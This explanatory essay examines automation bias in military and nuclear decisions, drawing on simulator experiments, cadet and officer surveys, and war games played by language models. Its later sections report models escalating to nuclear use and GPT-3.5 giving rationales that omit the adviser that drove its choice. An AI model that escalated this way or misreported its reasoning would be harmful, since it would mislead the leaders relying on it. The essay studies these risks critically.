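Tests on past attacks could make such a system look safer than it is. Suppose it names the right country in 95% of ordinary attacks but only 10% of attacks with a forged origin. If 2% of all attacks are forged, its overall accuracy is:

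(0.98 × 0.95) + (0.02 × 0.10) ≈ 93%

But attackers have the strongest reason to forge the origin of an attack that is serious enough to provoke retaliation. If 30% of those attacks are forged, the accuracy is:

(0.70 × 0.95) + (0.30 × 0.10) ≈ 70%

About three in ten counter-attacks would then hit the wrong country. These figures are invented, but the problem is real, because a hostile government that knew about the system could use it to turn the United States against a rival. Extra clues, such as the address, the language settings and the style of the code, would help less than they seem to, because one attacker can forge all of them.

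### The case for automatic defence

Some defence has to be automatic. At its peak, the 2025 spying campaign sent several requests per second, and a defender who waited for a person to assess each one would lose. Anthropic also argues that Claude is crucial for defenders because of the same abilities that attackers use, and its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the campaign. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it sells Claude, but the point about speed does not depend on trusting the company.

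Speed is a much better argument for automated blocking than for automated retaliation. If software blocks harmless traffic by mistake, an engineer can usually restore the connection, and a correct block stops the attack no matter who launched it. Officials can then take days or weeks to establish who was responsible. The decision is harder when defenders can end an attack only by disabling a computer abroad. They need to know which machine to disable and what else depends on it, but they can still decide later which government to punish.

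No armed conflict is publicly known to have started because an AI system blamed the wrong country for a cyberattack. This is only somewhat reassuring, because governments keep such operations secret and, as far as outsiders know, have rarely let software retaliate by itself. People have made similar mistakes and had time to correct them. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into Pentagon computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. Investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them.

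Human review helps only if the reviewers are willing to question the AI's output. A doctoral dissertation on automation bias in military cyber intelligence tested ways of encouraging this with 156 participants. It compared a control group with groups that challenged the output with adversarial questions, generated alternative scenarios, or used an aid for reasoning about probabilities. Adversarial questioning worked best, raising decision accuracy by 13 percentage points over the control group. It helped most when the evidence was ambiguous, as it often is when analysts try to attribute an attack.

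If the groups were equal in size, each had only 39 people, so the true benefit could be noticeably smaller or larger. The experiment also compared remedies and did not measure how often analysts accept wrong advice in their daily work. In 50 separate attack-and-defence exercises, people and AI working together detected about 71% of attempts at deception, compared with 46% for analysts alone and 39% for AI alone. Officials have time to question a machine's answer before they retaliate, but rarely before they need to block an attack.

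## Experiments on who over-trusts a machine

Accident inquiries can establish that a crew relied too much on a machine, but not how common the mistake is, because nobody investigates the days when people trusted a machine and it was right. Experimenters can give many people the same task, deliberately make the machine fail, and count how many notice. Psychologists did this with flight simulators in the 1990s, and political scientists have since adapted the method to military questions.

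### Missed problems in a flight simulator

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students each completed eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Skitka warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

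The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid overlooked 2.44 of the six on average, while students without it overlooked 0.18. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, give the same result as percentages, saying that people with an aid caught 59% of the unannounced problems and people without one caught 97%. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

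The aid still improved the students' overall performance. Splitting Skitka's averages by type of event shows where they gained and lost:

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid gained about 11 correct responses on the first group of events and lost about six on the second. The aid was worth having if all mistakes were equally serious, but not if the mistakes it caused were more than about 1.8 times as serious as the ones it prevented. In air defence, where the machine's rare failure may involve an airliner, the mistakes it causes could easily be far more serious.

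The students underrated the aid. They guessed that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were right, when both figures were 94%. People can apparently underrate a machine and still not check it, so asking officers how reliable they think a system is may reveal little about how they use it. The students who made more errors were more likely to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map.

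### Failing to look, and attempts to prevent it

The simulator students who followed wrong instructions might have seen the gauges and disbelieved them, or they might never have looked. Skitka tested this by asking 70 other students to imagine an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. The students made 18 choices, each time knowing how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They usually followed the more reliable source and had no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that the simulator students had not looked at the gauges. But the second test was easier, because these students had both readings in front of them and weren't flying at the same time.

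French and Lindsay describe a small NASA study from 1992 that put flight crews in a similar situation in a simulator. An automatic checklist suggested shutting down the first engine, although the instruments showed worse damage to the second. Three-quarters of the crews with this checklist shut down the first engine, compared with a quarter of those using a paper one. Recordings showed that crews with the automatic checklist discussed much less information before deciding.

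Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 students. Some worked in pairs, some saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction, and some were told beforehand that they must verify each one. None of these measures significantly reduced errors. Explaining automation bias to students reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they overlooked just as many unannounced events. The result for pairs is discouraging for armed forces that rely on a second reviewer. The second student was also solving arithmetic problems, but a military reviewer is likely to have other work too.

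In an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, making pilots of computerised aircraft accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Pilots were also likely to "remember" expected indications that had not been there. Investigators therefore have good reason to prefer recorded data to a crew's recollections, as they did after the Vincennes shootdown.

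### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn used a military task and a much larger sample. In 2022 they surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten real rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of seven or ten seconds.

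After most real answers, the software offered advice and let the participant change the answer. In the other rounds, it did neither. The software chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong and whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. It also described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested.

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people's background in AI increased. Someone who knows nothing about AI may reject it, someone who knows a little may overestimate their understanding, and someone who knows a lot may recognise its limits. They scored each person's background from 0 to 1, based on familiarity with AI, experience of using it, and two quiz questions that only 25 participants answered fully correctly. For rounds with AI advice, they estimated the chance *p* that a person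 with background *b* would switch:

ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] = constant + 1.289*b* − 1.547*b*²

The constant stands for everything else in the model, such as age and the difficulty of the round. The chance of switching was 20% at the lowest level of background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% at the highest level.

The fall is less certain than the rise. The 16% appears to be the equation's prediction for a perfect score of 1, but the highest score in the summary data was 0.86, for which the equation predicts about 19%. The curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, and three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so on this curve a little more background in AI meant slightly more switching for most people. However, in averages not adjusted for other factors, switching peaked at a lower score, near the participants' average of 0.22.

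The type of background also mattered. As familiarity with AI increased, the chance of switching rose from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%. As knowledge increased, measured by the quiz, the chance rose from 22% to 25%, then fell to 16%. Hearing a lot about AI may therefore make people more willing to accept its advice than understanding it does. An introductory course could conceivably increase an officer's reliance on AI before a longer one reduced it, but the survey compared different people rather than following the same people through training.

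Confidence in their own ability made people less willing to change their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

### Why switching is not the same as error

A person who switches may be correcting a mistake. Suppose two people each change their answer in 25 of 100 rounds, one only when the advice is right and the other only when it is wrong. Their switching rates are the same, but the first has corrected 25 mistakes and the second has made 25. The curve therefore shows how readily people accepted AI advice, and does not measure automation bias directly.

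Among participants who had done poorly during practice, those with more AI background switched more wisely. Nearly 70% of their switches corrected a mistake, compared with about half of switches by those with the least background. The overall switching rate cannot show this difference because it counts all switches, whether or not they corrected a mistake.

The task was also hard for most people. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, or 53%, while random guessing would give 50%. Someone who is nearly guessing is not obviously over-trusting when they follow an adviser described as extensively tested.

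### West Point cadets and matched civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and this time counted errors. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 took part. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analysed the rounds in which participants received AI advice and could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

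| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first row counts 20 errors in 516 trials for cadets and 143 in 1,592 for civilians. But the advice was correct in about half of these trials, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in that half. The second row excludes the trials with correct advice, which roughly doubles both rates, and adjusts for differences in age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores. The second row better measures how often people give in when the machine is wrong.

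Even the second row understates the effect of wrong advice, because such advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%. If their first answers were as accurate in the real rounds, wrong advice changed about 11% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the civilians'. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds were easier, but they suggest a larger gap between the groups than the published rates do.

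Kahn and colleagues conclude from the third row that the two groups were about equally prone to algorithm aversion, but this result is harder to accept. The cadets' 44.4% represents 229 trials, and they received correct advice in only about 258. If they really rejected correct advice in all 229, their first answer must have been wrong in at least 89% of the trials with correct advice, which is implausible given their practice scores. The count therefore seems to include cadets who kept their answer because the advice agreed with it. If so, we can't tell from it which group was more averse to algorithms.

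### Whether training explains the cadets' results

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and decision-making made cadets less prone to automation bias, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further than the study, since the researchers did not train anyone or compare trained cadets with untrained ones.

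The cadets scored much higher on AI background than the civilians, 0.41 compared with 0.25. But background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers adjusted for the other differences. The knowledge of AI that the survey measured therefore apparently does not fully explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often. They were also much better at recognising the aircraft, so they had more reason to trust their own answers. Adjusting for practice scores should account for some of this advantage, but five rounds measure skill only crudely.

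The civilians also came from nine countries, and the adjustment did not cover nationality. They had answered three years earlier, before chatbots were in wide use. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying an aircraft does not depend on the year and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. The first point is sound, but the second is doubtful because the researchers also attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to greater exposure since 2022. Young civilians surveyed in 2025 might have been more wary of AI advice, or more used to taking it.

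The cadets did pay attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the description mentioned extensive testing and 4.6% when it said testing was still under way, whereas the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Relying on such descriptions is sensible if they are accurate, but in the experiment the supposedly well-tested adviser was wrong just as often. An officer who relies on them could be misled by a supplier's exaggerated claims.

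### What senior officers say they trust

The closest evidence on senior officers comes from Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College. In October 2023, he surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. The armed forces draw their generals and admirals from such officers. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports nearly 100 usable responses and notes that the sample does not represent the whole US military.

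In *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), each officer read nine short scenarios about a war in which the US Army used a new AI technology. The scenarios randomly varied nine features, including the system's precision, how much control people kept, and how many civilians died. The officers rated their trust in the technology, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Ratings averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. They averaged 0.68 when people and the system shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Oversight under international rules raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation, but whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference.

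The number of civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust, which was 0.31 lower at the highest number than at the lowest. The measure has a weakness here, because an officer who gave a low rating to a system that had killed more than 1,000 civilians may have been condemning the outcome rather than doubting that the system would work as designed. The officers also never had to accept or reject a machine's advice, so the survey can't show how often they would have followed a wrong recommendation.

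Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve systems they do not trust. For example, a general might distrust a targeting system but still use it because superiors expect faster results.

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 students at civilian universities who were training to become officers. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, especially those that contributed most to the mission. This fits what some intelligence officials suspected after the false report about the Chinese ship, that younger staff were too trusting. But both surveys measured attitudes, and Skitka's students show that people with a low opinion of a machine may still fail to check it.

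### The risk from a machine that is nearly always right

Better technology may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Hawley observed much the same among Patriot crews. Someone who has checked a machine 200 times without finding an error has an understandable reason to skip the next check.

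A more accurate machine can be safer even if its user catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one aid is wrong in ten of 100 cases and its user catches six of the errors, so four get through. A better aid is wrong in one case per 100, but its user has relaxed and catches only a fifth of its errors. Fewer than one error per 100 cases then gets through, so the better aid is clearly preferable. But if the weather changes or the enemy adopts new camouflage, the better aid might become wrong in ten of 100 cases. If its user still catches only a fifth of the errors, eight get through, twice as many as with the worse aid. Checking less carefully can therefore be reasonable in normal conditions but become dangerous when conditions change.

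The aircraft experiments could not produce this effect because participants never experienced a long run of good advice. The advice was right only about half the time, and the main part of the experiment lasted ten rounds. People who have worked for months with a reliable system could be considerably more trusting than the cadets or the civilians.

### How far the results reach generals and ministers

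Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public partly by arguing that fairly junior personnel, not White House officials, would use a decision aid to identify aircraft. This is a good reason to apply the results to radar operators, but it also makes them less informative about ministers, who rarely see the image or the machine's recommendation. Ministers receive a report from people who have already decided how far to trust the machine, and the report may not mention a machine at all, as in the case of the Chinese ship.

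West Point cadets are an imperfect stand-in even for other soldiers. Horowitz told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Age had almost no effect on switching in the nine-country survey, but a general differs from a cadet in more than age. Decades of experience could help generals recognise an implausible result, or make them too confident about technology that did not exist when they trained. None of these experiments tested which effect is stronger.

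The West Point study also measured only errors of commission, not errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine doesn't flag it. Some Central Command staff reportedly made an error of omission before the Minab strike, when they expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence. The cadets' low error rate may not extend to such cases. In Skitka's experiment, explaining automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

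Institutions can also lead people to over-trust a machine when they would not do so in a laboratory. Kahn and colleagues point out that military procedures might instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, which is close to what happened to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Testing individual cadets would not detect this. Simulated nuclear crises with AI advisers are closer to the situation a leader would face, but they also leave out most of the organisation around the leader.

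### What a better study would need

Kahn and colleagues recommend testing sergeants, officers from other services and people later in their careers, and studying teams as well as individuals. To find out whether training works, researchers would also have to assign it at random and test everyone in the same year. They should record each person's first answer, then report how often wrong advice changed a correct answer and how often correct advice changed a wrong one. Reporting both figures would avoid the confusion over denominators in the West Point study.

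The machine in such a study should be right nearly all the time, as a system in service would be, and some of its failures should involve giving no output. Participants should be able to look up the original image or record, which should take some time, so that researchers can see who checks. Some teams should include a commander who receives only the finished report.

If the machine were realistically reliable, the study would need many officers and much of their time, because failures would be rare. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one at West Point, where the error rates were 8% and 18%. They would need about 175 wrong recommendations in each group, by the standard formula. If the machine is wrong in 2% of cases and each officer works through 100 cases, each officer sees two wrong recommendations. The study would then need about 90 officers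 per group, and probably more, because one person's two responses are likely to be similar. That is nearly as many officers in each group as Lushenko had in his whole survey, and each would have to take part for hours instead of minutes.

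## Simulated nuclear crises with AI advisers

No leader has fought a nuclear war with an AI adviser, so researchers simulate one. One experiment gave people an AI adviser and counted how many launched a nuclear strike. In other studies, language models play the leaders. These games have attracted more headlines, but they don't measure how much people trust AI.

### When the adviser and the data disagree

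Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* describes an undergraduate thesis experiment that put 113 people in much the same position as Stanislav Petrov in 1983. They read about five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. For each, they received 25 warning indicators and had 105 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

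Two of the three groups also saw risk assessments that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data. Tao had manipulated their content. One group saw sensible assessments in all four early crises, while for the other group, one of the four was absurdly high. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly reassuring, but the assessment gave a 67% chance of attack and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

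In that crisis, 11 of the 35 people whose adviser had always been reliable launched a strike (31.4%), compared with 3 of the 34 without an adviser (8.8%) and 4 of the 44 who had seen theirs fail (9.1%). The study had 113 participants, and its main result depends on about eight extra launches, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

The warning added no new information, because it drew on the same 25 indicators that everyone could read. It is unclear whether people trusted it because it came from a machine, since Tao had no group with a human adviser. A human expert with the same record might have been just as persuasive. Participants tended to launch when they put the chance of attack above about 61%, so anyone who accepted the figure of 67% was already above that threshold.

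Seeing one failure apparently removed the effect, so simulated failures are a promising and cheap form of training. However, the fifth crisis included only a false warning, and people who had seen the adviser fail might have dismissed a correct one too.

Most participants (68%) reported no relevant expertise, and taking a survey is very different from advising a president. Tao thinks real officials could be more careful because the stakes are higher, or more trusting because they would be under stress.

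Tao also ran the survey on two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times for each condition. Without the adviser, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With the reliable adviser, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. A second language model may therefore be a poor check on the first if it sees the first one's conclusion. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5's explanation left out the adviser and described the indicators themselves as high-risk.

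### War games between language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five early models play eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. They ran each model ten times from each of three starting situations, for a total of 150 games. Every day, each country could choose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack.

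All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly during a game. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions, and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in safety and following instructions, used them in about 7%.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 21 games, two models led rival nuclear powers and chose their actions simultaneously each turn. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.

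At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 20 of the 21 games. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in about one in six of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions on nuclear policy. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

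### How prompts and scoring change the result

GPT-5.2 also took part in a third study, by Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*. There, a model advised the only nuclear-armed country in a board game on its last move. Launching destroyed the other side and won the game, with no possibility of retaliation. The same model produced three very different results:

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | Nuclear use |
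|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a country through a crisis lasting many turns | Tactical weapons in 64% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options in a single decision | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Recommend the last move in a game that a launch would win | 93% to 100% of runs |

Part of the difference comes from what each study counts. If a model had a 5% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, it would use at least one in 64% of games lasting 20 turns. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of Payne's study, notes that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or something more severe in at most 11% of its actions.

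Payne's rules also rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. A model that made concessions would usually have lost territory, which makes the absence of concessions less surprising. In one scenario, the prompt described an imminent enemy attack and included the words "success requires decisive nuclear action". Two of the three all-out wars occurred in that scenario.

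A built-in accident rule turned two of the three games into all-out war. Once a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. It never substituted a milder one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of the two games and limited nuclear strikes in the other. The software imposed an accident in 86% of games. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, mistakenly reports this figure as the share of games in which the models chose unintended escalations.

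The rules do not fully explain the escalation. The software imposed 46 accidents in about 650 choices, so the models chose most of the escalation themselves. When GPT-5.2 played a 40-turn game against a copy of itself under the same scoring, neither side went beyond raising the possibility of nuclear use. League and Dawson (2026) ran another game between two nuclear-armed AI players and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the cause of such escalation is still unknown.

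Scoring can also distort comparisons between models. Rivera and colleagues gave a nuclear attack 60 points, non-violent escalation 12 and posturing 4. When the game began without a conflict, GPT-3.5 had a slightly higher average score than GPT-4-Base, although GPT-4-Base launched 17 times as many nuclear attacks. GPT-3.5 scored higher because it took about twice as many actions overall, and the points for milder ones added up.

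Small changes in wording had large effects. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the English rate to 93%. Country names also mattered. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. They caution that some of this difference may be appropriate, because countries have different nuclear policies.

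An informal test suggests that newer models can be similarly sensitive. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether to destroy a missile battery, killing 1,000 enemy civilians to save 1,000 civilians on its own side. Its answer was yes in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Iranian and in none of 32 when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern.

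Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, find this sensitivity encouraging. They partly replicated Rivera and colleagues' game using one small model, Mistral-7B. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

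Their result shows that staff can make a model more cautious, though they tested only one model, with ten games for each change. It also means a model's advice may depend heavily on an instruction of fewer than 50 words written by a staff member. A leader who doesn't know about the instruction could easily mistake that person's preference for the machine's analysis.

### Why a game score is not a forecast

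Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that these games provide data on language models, not on how people behave in a nuclear crisis. They are not surprised that the models escalate, because much of the published writing on nuclear strategy concerns threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Officials' private doubts rarely end up in the training data.

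The objection is sound, and there are other reasons not to treat a game score as a forecast. A model advising a real president would have different instructions and documents, and staff would choose which of its answers to pass on. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', so we can't tell from their figures whether a model is more aggressive than an official would be.

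The games do reveal one weakness that would matter to a real leader, which is that a model's advice can change when the same question is repeated. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who receives a single recommendation can't see this variation, and may treat the recommendation as firm when another run would have produced a different one.

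### The case for AI in nuclear warning

Most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of any launch, so AI's realistic role is to help detect an attack and advise leaders about it. Software can search far more satellite images than analysts can, and might detect missile launchers leaving their bases hours or days before anyone fires. Leaders would then have time to telephone the other side, which they may not have once missiles are in the air.

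AI could also reduce human error. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a war-gaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, expects it to improve early warning and reduce the dangers of fear, anger and fatigue. Fear, however, may have helped restrain leaders in past nuclear crises. Schneider also warns, in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, that new commanders-in-chief may not understand how uncertain AI's output is.

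Faster analysis would give leaders more time to decide. If software classified a launch in one minute instead of five, they would gain four minutes of a missile flight that lasts about 30 minutes. The extra time would help only if they used it to check the warning. Tong Zhao of Princeton University points out that extremely short timelines give military planners more reason to rely on AI.

One proposal in the LessWrong critique is to let AI veto an escalation but never start one. This would prevent some disasters, but an enemy might try to deceive the software into blocking a justified response. It would be safer if the software could only require a second review.

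All these proposals are hard to test. Developers can train a warning system on data from missile tests and space launches, but nobody has recorded a real nuclear attack. They can measure how often the system raises false alarms in peacetime, but must rely on simulations to estimate how well it would recognise an attack.

### A hypothetical warning, from the satellite to the president

In a hypothetical crisis between the United States and a nuclear-armed rival, the rival moves its mobile missile launchers out of their bases for an annual exercise, and no attack is coming.

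| What happens | Mistaken belief that changes the decision | Independent check that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A vision model labels the movement "wartime dispersal" with 92% confidence. | The score is the chance that the rival is preparing for war. | An analyst compares the pictures with those from last year's exercise. |
| Another program combines this label with other intelligence and gives a 70% chance of attack within a day. | Past forecasts of 70% have come true 70% of the time. | A team that has not seen the forecast makes its own estimate from the raw data. |
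| A language model writes a report citing three agencies, which all used the same pictures. | Three sources have confirmed the dispersal. | An editor traces every claim to its original source. |
| A staff officer asks a second language model to review the report, and it agrees. | Another machine has independently checked the evidence. | The officer gives the second model the raw data without the first one's conclusion. |
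| The president hears that an attack is likely and that the AI system recommends putting bombers on alert. | The recommendation is firm. | Staff repeat the question in different words and report how often the answer changes. |
| The rival sees the bombers and alerts its own forces, and the forecast rises to 85%. | New evidence has confirmed the warning. | The president calls the rival's leader, and analysts separate reactions to American moves from earlier evidence. |

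Counting the same pictures three times would greatly exaggerate the chance of an attack. If that chance was 1 in 100 before the launchers moved, and such a movement is ten times as likely before an attack as at other times, one report of it raises the chance to about 9%. A program that treats the three reports as independent multiplies the odds by ten three times and arrives at 91%.

The president may also want to believe an AI forecast. Schneider ran a war game in which players on the brink of nuclear conflict received a cyber weapon to use against the enemy's nuclear command system. Players were told that the weapon's effects were uncertain, but they ignored this because it seemed to offer a way out. Those with limited nuclear expertise were more likely to use it. A president with no good options could likewise ignore the uncertainty in an AI forecast, especially if the forecast supports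 something the president already wanted to do.

In this example, the president has time for every check in the table because no missile has been launched. The president can also wait for satellites and radar to detect a launch. Waiting gives up the chance to strike first, but American missile submarines at sea could still retaliate. If the AI system had reported missiles in flight, the president would have only minutes. The direct sensor data might then be the only check left, as it was for the officers at NORAD and Strategic Air Command.

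## Whether explanations help a commander judge a machine

Commanders who have no time to check a recommendation against independent data may still want to know the reasons for it. From 2017 to 2021 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called Explainable AI to build systems that explain their outputs. Its results and later experiments suggest that an explanation helps when it makes a wrong answer easy to spot. Otherwise, it often makes people more willing to accept the answer, even when it is wrong.

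### What DARPA tried

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the two kinds of user DARPA had in mind: an intelligence analyst whose software picks out activity worth investigating, and an operator who decides which missions to give an autonomous vehicle. Both need to know when the system is likely to fail. Eleven teams built explainable systems, another team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the work.

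At the time, the most accurate methods tended to be the hardest to explain. Some teams modified neural networks so that individual parts corresponded to things people recognise, such as a wheel. Others used models with a readable structure. A third group treated the network as a black box, fed it many inputs, and fitted a simpler model to its outputs. Users saw the results as heat maps, written sentences, diagrams or similar examples from the training data.

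DARPA's evaluation plan compared people who received full, partial or no explanations, and people who used a conventional system. It measured whether users liked the explanations, could predict what the system would do, performed better, and trusted the system only when they should. DARPA needed all these measures because people can like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions.

Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a DARPA presentation, that the teams tested 12,700 people, 10,800 of them without supervision. Users preferred systems that gave explanations. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. That last finding would be useful to commanders, but the presentation gives no figures for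 it and credits a report from May 2019, when the programme had two years left to run. One of the teams, at Oregon State University, compared types of explanation in a series of studies. The title of its account, *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), suggests that the comparisons did not at first show one type to be best.

The programme's best evidence of a benefit comes from a study of StarCraft II players, reported in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021). Players with 50 to 100 hours' experience of the computer game defended a base with two squads and could hand one to an AI. They began with what the researchers call "impressively wrong" ideas about how the AI worked, partly because they had played against other game software. After studying explanations of the AI's past moves, they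 better understood when it would do well and scored higher with its help. The researchers found no evidence of such an improvement without explanations.

These players studied the explanations in replays, with time to think. An earlier, more complicated version of the task had gone badly, and Druce and colleagues concluded that nobody could explain such a sophisticated AI to a non-expert in an hour. The study is therefore good evidence for using explanations in training, but weak evidence for showing them to a commander during an attack.

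### How a heat map can mislead

A heat map colours the parts of a picture that most affected a model's score. To make one, an analyst can cover a small patch of the picture, run the model again, record how far the score falls, and repeat for every patch. Suppose a model gives a photograph a score of 0.92 for "tank". Covering the turret lowers the score to 0.90, but covering the track marks in the mud lowers it to 0.35. The map shows the mud in bright red and the turret in a faint tint, so the analyst can see that the model has wrongly learned to rely on the track marks.

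Often the map is harder to interpret, because it shows only which area affected the score. If the whole vehicle is red, an analyst will probably conclude that the model recognised a tank, but the score might depend on the gun barrel, the paint or a camera fault in that area. The map for a wrong label, such as "missile launcher", could be red in the same place.

Covering one patch at a time can also hide what the model depends on. Suppose either the turret or the mud is enough for a high score. The score then stays at 0.91 when one is covered and drops to 0.10 only when both are. The map would show neither as important, although the high score requires at least one.

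Even an accurate description of the model can mislead someone who reads it as evidence about the enemy. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) criticises explanation tools for confusing correlation with cause, and notes that they can highlight variables with no statistical relationship to the outcome. For example, a model might detect running engines by taking the reading of a heat sensor and subtracting the air temperature:

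engine heat = sensor reading − air temperature

A tool that measures how much each input changes the answer would rank air temperature as important. The calculation does depend on air temperature, but a warm day doesn't indicate that an engine is running.

### How a written rationale can mislead

A written rationale explains an output in a sentence such as "this is a tank because it has a turret and tracks". In one design that Gunning and Aha describe, developers train a second neural network to write these sentences without identifying the features the original network used. The second network could learn that sentences about tanks usually mention turrets, and mention a turret even when the original network had responded to mud in the image. The rationale would still be convincing because tanks do have turrets and tracks.

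Developers can test an explanation such as "this is a tank because it has a turret" by editing the turret out of the picture. If the model's score for "tank" barely changes, the turret was probably not the reason. A commander who sees only the explanation can't run this test.

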